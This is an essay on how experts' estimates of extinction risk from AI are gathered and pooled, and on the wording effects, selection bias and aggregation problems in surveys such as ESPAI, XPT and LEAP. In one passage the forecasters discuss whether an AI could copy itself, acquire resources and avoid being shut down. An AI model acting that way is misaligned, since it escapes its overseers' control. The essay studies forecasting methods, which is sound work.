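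This doesn't show that any researcher contradicted themselves, because nobody saw more than one of the first three questions. Chance is also a poor explanation, because if the two groups had held the same views on average, a gap of at least 3.2 points between their means would occur less than one time in a hundred. Some participants would therefore probably have given the narrower event a higher probability than they would have given the broader one. The survey can't show who they were or how many there were.

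Naming loss of control may have helped respondents picture how a disaster would happen. Some may also have misread the question and estimated how likely extinction would be once people had lost control, which is a higher probability.

The fourth question gives better evidence of inconsistency within individuals, because the same people answered it and one of the other three. Their mean for an extremely bad outcome was 9.0%, while their answers to the other three questions average about 16.6%. The first figure should have been higher, because extinction is only one of the things that could count as extremely bad, and assuming that machines will surpass people at everything should make such an outcome more likely. A few participants may think that permanent disempowerment would not be extremely bad, but this can hardly account for a gap of more than seven percentage points. At least some researchers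 must have given two inconsistent answers.

The most likely reason is that the fourth question made people think about the other ways the future could go. Someone who would say 20% when asked only about extinction might say 10% when asked to divide 100% among several outcomes, because they have to leave room for the good and middling ones. Grace and colleagues call the answers to the four questions mostly consistent. That is fair for the medians, which are all 5% or 10%, but the highest mean is more than twice the lowest.

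It is also unclear what outcome the participants had in mind. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* on methods that the questions include disempowerment because the group wanted to cover any outcome that would effectively be the end of humanity. It acknowledges that the answers don't show how much of the probability is for everyone dying, but says there is some evidence that the share is low. Some participants commented on other kinds of disaster. Most headlines in January 2024 nevertheless said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts.

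### Two dates for nearly the same event

The survey also asks when machines will be able to do everything that people do, and the answer differs by half a century or more depending on the wording. One version asks when unaided machines will be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other asks when machines will be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Both tell participants to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

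| Survey round | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation such as surgery consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the one for tasks.

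Different people probably answered the two versions. The 2023 survey received 1,714 answers about tasks and 774 about occupations, together fewer than the number of participants. If AI Impacts did divide participants between the versions, the gap again shows how random groups respond to different questions, not that anyone holds contradictory beliefs.

Grace and colleagues do not know why forecasts for occupations and tasks differ, but they point out that the questions differ in more than one word. Before the question about occupations, participants estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem further away. Only the question about tasks told participants to assume that science would continue without major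 disruption. Participants may also have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations.

Another experiment within the survey made an even smaller change to the question. Half of the participants estimated how many years it would take for the chance of machines doing every task to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of machines doing every task within 10, 20 and 40 years. These are two ways of describing the same beliefs, but in 2023 the first group put a 50% chance 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away.

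AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves, giving equal weight to the two groups, which answered different versions of the question. This is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows which version is more accurate, but the resulting date depends on the equal weighting. A survey that used only one version would have given a date several years earlier or later.

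A researcher who expects machines to surpass people in 2042 has a reason to give extinction within 100 years a higher probability than one who expects this to happen in 2098. If asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" can move that date by decades, an estimate of extinction risk that relies on the date may be just as unstable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, lists this sensitivity to wording among the main limitations of expert surveys.

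### Percentages and "1 in X"

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, college graduates' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, the largest known effect of this kind. Their median for extinction from any cause also fell, from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

The institute added examples of rare events and, at the same time, switched the answer format to "1 in X". Four randomly assigned groups would be enough to separate the two effects, with each format tested both with and without the examples.

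A larger sample would not remove an error that the survey's format causes in everyone's answers. Surveying ten times as many researchers would only reduce the margin of error on the mean, from about 1.2 percentage points to about 0.4 for the main question in the 2023 ESPAI.

Grace and colleagues think the effect seen in the graduates might also appear to some degree in AI researchers, though the researchers' training with numbers could protect them. AI Impacts says it knows of only one observation of the effect, and gives several reasons to doubt that it matters much for ESPAI. A researcher who believes the risk is one in a million and wants to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many participants answered 10% or 50%, and it is hard to believe that they meant something tiny. Researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI also give figures similar to, or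 somewhat higher than, those of researchers who have not, even though they have had more time to notice that a few per cent is a large risk.

The argument about whole numbers assumes that people have a tiny figure in mind before they answer. Ed, who guessed 5% for an eruption at Yellowstone, had no such figure. Many people who have thought a lot about AI risk may have started because it worried them, so they are not a neutral group either. The point about answers of 10% and 50% is more convincing, because an AI researcher who says 50% is presumably not confused about whether the risk is closer to one in two or one in a million.

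If researchers gave far lower answers in the "1 in X" format, that wouldn't show the lower answers were right, because a list of very rare events may pull estimates down just as a scale from 0 to 100 may pull them up. AI Impacts could measure the effect at almost no extra cost by giving the new format to a random part of its next sample. Finding out which format is more accurate would require testing both on rare events with known frequencies.

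### Who answers

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part, and their views may differ from those of the researchers who did. Some declined for reasons related to the subject. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions and told Scientific American that many were written from the perspective of people who expect doom. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

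Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, did not respond to the AI Impacts survey because she generally ignores requests for work from strangers. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people, who get fewer emails. She also objects that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics. An earlier survey by another team gives some support to her guess about junior people. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the researchers who responded to that survey in 2019 had fewer publications or citations than those who did not, and were more likely to work at universities.

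AI Impacts has checked for several kinds of bias. Its invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so most people could not have known the survey would mention extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. AI Impacts calculates that the medians would still have been 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped a question had been among the least worried.

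Researchers who already feared AI may well have been keener to take part in the survey. Its best check for this looked only at participants who had given little or very little thought to the effects of machines smarter than people. Their median was also 5%, so worried researchers can't be the reason the overall median was that high.

This check does not cover people like Dietterich, who did not take part because they disliked the questions. AI Impacts suggests, from a tiny informal poll, that such people could make up around 10% of those who did not respond, though it thinks even this is unlikely. On the question about extremely bad outcomes, 57.8% of participants gave a probability of at least 5%. If 10% of the people who did not respond would have answered zero, and everyone else would have answered as the participants did, that share would fall to about 53% and the median would still be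 at least 5%. If the objectors made up 20% of those who did not respond, the share would be about 48% and the median would drop below 5%.

Other differences in who took part could bias the result in either direction. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to take part, but they gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so including more of them would raise the result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys like this may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Such people might expect powerful AI sooner and still think it will be safe.

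Critics have also objected that AI Impacts took money from organisations connected with effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on AI's dangers. AI Impacts replies that it had little reason to please anyone because it had no trouble finding funds for this work. Its experiments with question wording are a better defence, since anyone can see from them how much the answers depend on the wording.

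Dietterich's more serious complaint is that most participants do not analyze the risk carefully. AI Impacts largely accepts this. It says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and that one purpose of the survey is to test the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. The survey refutes that claim even if every estimate in it is far too high, because the answers only have to be sincere.

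Questions about worry measure something different from questions about probability. In another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. Portfolio points out that this does not contradict ESPAI, because someone can think extinction fairly likely and still worry more about other problems. ESPAI's own participants seem to fit this description. In the newest round, 83% said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same about very powerful AI with the wrong goals.

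### Asking people who are already worried

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on threats to humanity's survival asked people who lead work on AI safety a similar question. Of those who replied, 59 agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%.

| Group | Answers | Median | Mean |
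|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 1,489 (all three wordings) | 10% (main wording) | 18.2% (all three wordings) |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard talk, before it began, March 2026 | 89 | 50% | 50.5% |

The safety leaders' figures are much higher than the researchers', even though the leaders considered only the years before 2100 and the main ESPAI question has no deadline. The leaders also answered more than a year later, after considerable progress in AI. Some of the difference may come from their knowledge, since they have studied the danger for years. Selection surely contributes too, because people who think the danger is small seldom make a career of preventing it. Neither the survey nor a comparison with ESPAI can separate these two effects.

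*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of a Harvard audience that had come to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that advanced AI would kill everyone. Respondents chose among seven probability ranges and were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Answers in the lowest range, "under 5%", were counted as 2.5%, so someone who thought the risk was one in a million counted the same in the average as someone who thought it was 4%.

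After about an hour of talk and discussion, the median rose from 50% to 70%. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 raised them. Nine of the fifteen people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did and two lowered theirs. The audience may have learned something, or may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Either way, a pool of forecasts from the same 89 people would have had quite a different median depending on whether it was collected before or after the discussion that evening.

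Interviews can be even more selective than surveys. The non-profit Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade says that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

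Any single estimate from these groups depends on how much each group counts. If every person counts equally, adding the 59 safety leaders to the 1,489 researchers raises the mean from 18.2% to 18.8%. If the two groups count equally, the mean is about 26%. The survey answers don't show whether to treat a safety leader as one more researcher, as the first method does, or to treat the leaders as a separate source of knowledge as good as all the researchers together, as the second does.

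### A share of the panel reported as a probability

Mistakes can also arise after the experts have answered. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outdoes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The scenarios are too loosely defined to measure whether they have come true, so the institute asked members to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality.

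The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After a reader, supported by titotal, pointed out that the answer meant something different, the institute changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose that scenario.

The share of panelists an expert expects to judge progress rapid can differ greatly from the probability that expert gives to rapid progress. Suppose one expert is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of panelists to judge it rapid anyway. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist will call it rapid, and otherwise expects none of them to. Both would give 23% as the expected share, although only the second thinks rapid progress is possible.

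## Whether estimates that differ a thousandfold can be averaged

Experts can appear to disagree when they have only understood a question differently. To prevent this, the organisers of the XPT, the 2022 contest on threats to humanity, spent about six months writing definitions, some several pages long. They counted humanity as extinct only if fewer than 5,000 people remained. Participants then had months to argue about the risks. At the end, some still gave AI more than a one-in-three chance of causing extinction by 2100, while others gave it less than one in a million.

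### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on questions about the next year or two. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or threats to humanity in general.

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped to run the tournament, described its four stages in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their answers. In the third stage the organisers merged the teams, so that the two groups had to discuss the questions together. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

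Every participant estimated the chances of extinction and of catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of people within a five-year period. They also answered some of 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024.

The organisers set money aside to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030. A prize payable in 2100 would motivate nobody, so for the long-range questions they asked participants for their own beliefs without any reward, and paid them for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash.

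Karger and his colleagues tested paying people to predict others' forecasts. They asked 1,500 members of the public about events whose outcomes would soon be known. A third received no reward, a third earned money for being close to the truth, and a third earned money for being close to superforecasters' forecasts. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid one. This is good evidence for using the method on questions where superforecasters are known to be accurate, but on extinction the method rewards accuracy only if the superforecasters are right.

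### What the two groups predicted

The medians below summarize participants' own beliefs at the end of the tournament. The experts in each row are specialists in that risk, except in the last row. That row covers natural causes such as asteroids and includes all the experts.

| Event | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| Extinction from AI by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
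| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Extinction from nuclear war by 2100 | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes by 2100 | 0.004% | about the same | 1 |

The experts gave higher estimates for some risks but agreed with the other group on natural causes, where both could start from records of past impacts and eruptions. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The gap between their AI estimates is largest for 2030 when measured as a ratio, and for 2100 when measured in percentage points.

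The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 still fell from 6% to 3% over the tournament, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The experts' median was twelve times the superforecasters' at the start and about eight times at the end. Karger puts little weight on this narrowing. Some of the debates he followed were excellent, but in the less useful ones, an expert might cite the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence.

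Dropouts could also have moved the medians. A reader of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Suppose five experts say 1%, 3%, 6%, 9% and 15%, which gives a median of 6%. If the two with the highest estimates leave, the median falls to 3%, although nobody has changed their mind. Karger thinks the people who left would probably not have changed their forecasts much, so he worries less about the final figures than about what the tournament shows about persuasion.

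The organisers also had to take whoever was willing to spend months on the project. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, which probably raised the experts' estimates. Three superforecasters refused to take part because they thought the risks too small to be worth forecasting. However, some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part, so it is unknown what a random sample of either group would have said.

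Participants also shared some of their sources. The background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates or surveys, four of which gave 5%. Anyone who trusted that list had a reason to answer close to 5%. The superforecasters had the same list but ended far below 5%. The list alone therefore can't explain why the groups disagreed, though the experts may have trusted it more.

People who were good at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This may not be a reason to give them more weight, because most superforecasters gave low estimates. Someone with a low estimate would have predicted those well just by assuming that others agreed.

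### The spread behind the medians

A chart that runs from 0% to 100% hides most of the disagreement about AI. Half of the superforecasters put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.38% or less, so their answers clump together next to zero. A logarithmic scale, on which each step is a factor of ten, separates them. One in a thousand and one in a million are then three steps apart, as are one in a million and one in a billion.

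On that scale, the nonzero estimates from the 88 superforecasters who answered this question span eleven steps, so the highest is about 100 billion times the lowest. An analyst can plot the answers of exactly zero only by replacing them with a tiny number, such as one in a quadrillion.

Most of the 29 AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 between one in a thousand and near certainty, spread fairly evenly, and two gave far lower answers. Their answers for 2030 cover about ten steps. The 15 specialists in threats to humanity in general agreed more closely about 2100, within one or two steps, but they also disagreed widely about 2030.

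These extremes depend on a few people, so the range without the top and bottom 5% of answers is a better guide. Across the superforecasters and experts, excluding the seven people who said zero, that range runs from about one in a million to 37%, a difference of roughly 400,000 times.

The published confidence intervals are far narrower than the spread of individual estimates. For the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100, the upper end of the superforecasters' 95% interval is only about twice the lower end. Like the interval in the MIT study, it measures how much the result might change with a different group of similar people, not how much the forecasters disagree.

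If 88 answers are listed from lowest to highest, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs roughly from the 35th answer to the 54th. If those two answers are 0.2% and 0.6%, the interval is the same whether the 34 people below it all said 0.1% or all said zero, and whether the 34 above it said 1% or 99%. Recruiting four times as many people would make the interval about half as wide, but the answers would be as far apart as before.

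### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

Some critics thought the XPT had asked too much of its participants, with 59 questions on many subjects. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute therefore brought together 22 people to discuss AI alone. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given very low estimates in the XPT. The other eleven were worried about AI and were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

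Participants read background material, wrote to each other and held video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical member of the concerned group spent 31. They estimated the probability of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues defined this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. For a collapse to count, the world's population would have to stay below one million, or its yearly output below a trillion dollars, for at least a million years.

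| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Median of the sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants said that something other than the other side's arguments had changed their estimates. The unusual definition was not the main cause of the gap, since the groups also disagreed about whether more than 60% of people would die within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median probability was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

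Misunderstanding also seems a poor explanation, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Lack of knowledge may explain why many researchers are unworried, or people who are already worried may read more about safety. But these sceptics had spent about two working weeks on the subject, and their estimates remained near one in a thousand.

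The participants searched for events before 2030 that would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If it didn't happen, they would have to lower their estimate only to about 0.09% to be consistent. By the participants' own forecasts, learning whether an event of this sort had happened would close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

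Several surprising events together might change people's estimates more than any one alone. The organisers asked about each event separately because nobody could work through every combination of dozens of events. People may also be poor at predicting how they will react to news.

### Disagreements about how the world changes

The groups agreed on more than their estimates suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. The concerned group saw a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, meaning extinction, a large fall in population or very low human well-being.

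Timing explains part of the difference. The concerned group's median forecast was that AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics' median was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

The Forecasting Research Institute traces much of this difference to general outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents, and expected something similar when AI became much more capable than people. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics considered a poor way to predict the future.

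A reader of the institute's summary objected that this shows a difference in outlook only if the concerned group also trusts such arguments on other subjects. Another suggested that the group had little choice, because someone who predicts a break with history can't rely on history for support. The XPT gives some evidence of a broader difference, since people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. They may see the world as fragile, or they may think AI will make the other dangers worse, which would also make the estimates rise together.

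The same study suggests that people within each group influence one another, which would mean that eleven estimates from one group are not independent. For both groups, one of the most informative events was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI.

In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with opponents in other fields, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and most of the others said it was complicated. But opponents in such projects can often run a study together and see the result, whereas the participants in the AI project had only arguments and forecasts.

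### What the average of two camps means

The two groups ended at 20% and 0.12%, a ratio of more than 160. Averaging these estimates gives a figure that neither group holds. The arithmetic mean is about 10%, which is half the concerned group's estimate and more than 80 times the sceptics'. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of about 1.7%, which is about a twelfth of the concerned group's estimate and 14 times the sceptics'.

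As supporters of the arithmetic mean argue, 10% is still reasonable for a minister who gives each camp an even chance of being right. But that even chance would be the minister's own judgement, not a finding of the study, because the organisers chose eleven people for each side so that the sides would disagree. If they had chosen nine sceptics for every concerned participant, the weighted mean of the same two estimates would have been about 2%.

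A minister who keeps both estimates can also change how much to trust each camp as evidence arrives. Suppose the concerned camp thinks there is a 30% chance that METR will find the dangerous abilities by 2030, and the sceptics think there is a 1% chance. A minister who started with equal trust in both should give the concerned camp about 97% of the weight if METR finds the abilities by then, and about 41% if it doesn't.

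### Asking about slow and rapid progress

Another way to deal with disagreement is to ask experts for separate estimates under different assumptions. If they disagree about extinction mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve, their estimates should be closer once they assume the same speed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth wave of LEAP, the institute's repeated survey of experts, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It gives the median expert's probability, under slow and rapid scenarios of AI progress, that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it equals or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

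| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The typical expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. These estimates cover catastrophes, many of which would leave most people alive, so they can't be compared directly with the XPT's figures for extinction.

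The speed of progress clearly matters to these experts, but it can't explain most of the disagreement in the XPT. If two people accept both LEAP figures for 2100, but one is certain that progress will be slow and the other that it will be rapid, their estimates will be 2% and 10%, a fivefold difference. The XPT's estimates of extinction from AI differed by a factor of hundreds of thousands, even without the most extreme answers. Most of that difference must come from disagreement about what happens at a given speed of progress.

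The 22-person study supports the same conclusion. The sceptics gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. Even if every catastrophe they foresee requires it, assuming that it arrives raises their estimate only from 0.12% to about 0.13%. The concerned group's estimate rises from 20% to about 23%, so the ratio between the two hardly changes. Assuming an earlier date has more effect. In a survey after the XPT, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1% when they assumed that AI with human-level general abilities, or with a similarly large effect on the world, would exist by 2070. That is still below the 3% the AI experts gave without any such assumption.

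The institute published only medians for the ninth wave's catastrophe questions, so readers cannot calculate how much closer individual experts' estimates were within each scenario. The experts' written reasons suggest that they still disagreed substantially. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures first.

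Superforecasters are not more optimistic than the experts about every kind of disaster. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a smaller disaster, defined as an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The experts gave 62%. Both groups expect serious harm, so they disagree mostly about how likely it is to become vastly worse.

### Three ways to read the disagreement

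The experts' disagreement may reflect how uncertain the future is. A pooled forecast that shows the full spread of estimates can reflect both each expert's own uncertainty and an outsider's uncertainty about which expert is right. On this view, averaging estimates that differ a thousandfold is no less reasonable than averaging ones that differ twofold.

That is a sound defence of a pooled distribution, but a single pooled percentage omits the spread, and readers may infer from it that the true probability lies between the two groups' estimates. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he resists this inference. People may be so bad at judging small probabilities that both groups' estimates are far too high, or the people who agreed to take part may have been less worried than those who did not.

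The follow-up study gives more support to the view that the camps use incompatible models, and that researchers should report each camp's estimate separately. An estimate of 0.12% may be about right if the world changes as the sceptics expect, and 20% may be about right if AI resembles the arrival of humans, but neither camp expects a world halfway between the two. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), by the economist Matt Clancy, weighs the benefits of scientific progress against the dangers of new technology, and some of its conclusions depend on whether he uses the XPT superforecasters' estimates or the experts'. Karger considers such a comparison the best use of the forecasts, because readers can see from it when to be unsure of a conclusion.

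Dividing the experts into two camps is partly artificial, though. The follow-up had two groups because its organisers recruited from the two ends of the range. Among the XPT's AI experts, the estimates were spread fairly evenly from one in a thousand to near certainty, with no obvious place to divide them. Reporting one number for each camp would leave out everyone in the middle. It would be better to report each camp's reasoning separately and show the whole range of estimates.

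The most pessimistic interpretation is that people disagree because none of them has any evidence. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) come closest to this in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, when they try to explain why so few participants changed their minds. Ideal reasoners who shared their best arguments for four months should have moved towards each other. The organisers suggest that the participants behaved more like ordinary people, who look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when the outcome is unlikely ever to embarrass them. They support this by reporting that the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. This group also overestimated others' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

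The second finding suggests that worried participants overestimated how common their views were. The first has a more innocent explanation, which is that someone who thinks AI will become dangerous around 2045 should, without any bias, be calm about 2024 and alarmed about 2100. The organisers' explanation could also apply to the sceptics, who had just as little reason to fear being proved wrong about 2100. It may explain why both sides were stubborn, but it does not show which is mistaken.

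Nor does lasting disagreement prove that evidence is absent. Karger points out that thousands of economists still argue about why some countries grew faster than others, although they have decades of data. What the XPT shows is that the available evidence was too weak, or too open to interpretation, to move people who already had a view. Accuracy on the short-range questions can't yet settle the matter either, because it did not correlate with beliefs about extinction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

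Some decisions don't require settling the disagreement. A safeguard that costs 100 million pounds and prevents a loss of 100 billion is worth buying if the chance of that loss is above 0.1%, so both camps in the follow-up would buy it. If it cost 1 billion, the chance would have to be above 1%, and only the concerned camp would buy it. The safeguard would still be worth buying at either average, 10% or 1.7%, but an official who saw only one of those averages would not learn that the sceptics disagreed.

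The XPT's participants agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce the risks, experts and superforecasters both gave the largest share to AI. They agreed less about how to divide $50 billion in a world that had spent nothing on reducing the risks. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave the largest share of that sum to preventing nuclear war and the second largest to AI.

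## Whether a track record can vouch for an extinction estimate

A reader who can't judge two experts' arguments can still ask which of them has been right before. The XPT's participants have such a record because they also forecast events only two or three years away. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published an analysis of the 38 questions whose answers were known by then. The questions covered subjects including AI, renewable energy, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

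### Thirty-eight questions with answers

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical participant. If individual scores follow a bell curve, the median beat about 84% of the participants. Defenders of pooling can count this as a success, because although the mean of several forecasts always scores at least as well as the typical forecast among them, the gain is not always this large.

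Two simple rules also did well, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. Individual participants did not beat either rule. The median forecast may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

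This result favours the critics. Even when past data were available, a panel of specialists and proven forecasters did no better than someone extending a line on a graph, and there are no past human extinctions to extrapolate from. The no-change rule also shows that a perfect record can mean little. Applied to extinction, the rule predicts every year that humanity will survive. That prediction has always been right, but nobody would be alive to record it being wrong.

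But a comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the 3rd percentile, so critics can't conclude that the participants knew nothing.

The two groups of participants were about equally accurate overall, but they differed on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
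|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave the four results between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. A single cause, faster progress than anyone expected, probably explains all four. A reader who had trusted the groups equally and counted the results as one, with a typical ratio of 2.8, would now give the experts' view of AI progress 74% of their trust. If the results were independent, the reader should instead multiply the four ratios and favor the experts' view by about 65 to 1.

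Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and it did. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, some experts regard all the misses since 2022 as one large correlated error that need not continue, while others suspect that the superforecasters' usual method of starting from historical frequencies and adjusting them slightly works badly for AI.

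These results weaken the case for giving tested generalists more weight. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all the XPT's extinction estimates, but they wrote in AI as Normal Technology that anyone who uses them should prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research had found that specialists forecast worse. In the XPT, though, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance, and the specialists did better on AI.

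Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, but there the experts were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Specialists who expect rapid change in their own field will seem to have good foresight whenever that change happens.

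The superforecasters' error on AI cannot fully explain their disagreement with the experts about extinction, because they still gave lower estimates than the experts when assuming that human-level AI would exist by 2070.

The institute also checked whether participants' accuracy correlated with their views on the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so neither the worried nor the unworried can claim that the better forecasters agree with them. Weighting people by their scores on these questions would probably barely change the pooled estimate of extinction.

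A weak link between forecasting skill and extinction estimates could still exist. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes about 100 questions to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones, and 38 of the XPT's questions have resolved. Suppose the true correlation is 0.2, and half of the variation in scores is luck. The expected correlation between scores and estimates is then 0.14. With 169 people, chance alone can produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the link would be detected only about half the time.

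### How many forecasts it takes to expose a bad habit

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a very long record would not help, because ordinary scoring hardly penalises people who overestimate rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% to an event whose true chance is one in a million.

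F is the better forecaster by construction. But for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score.

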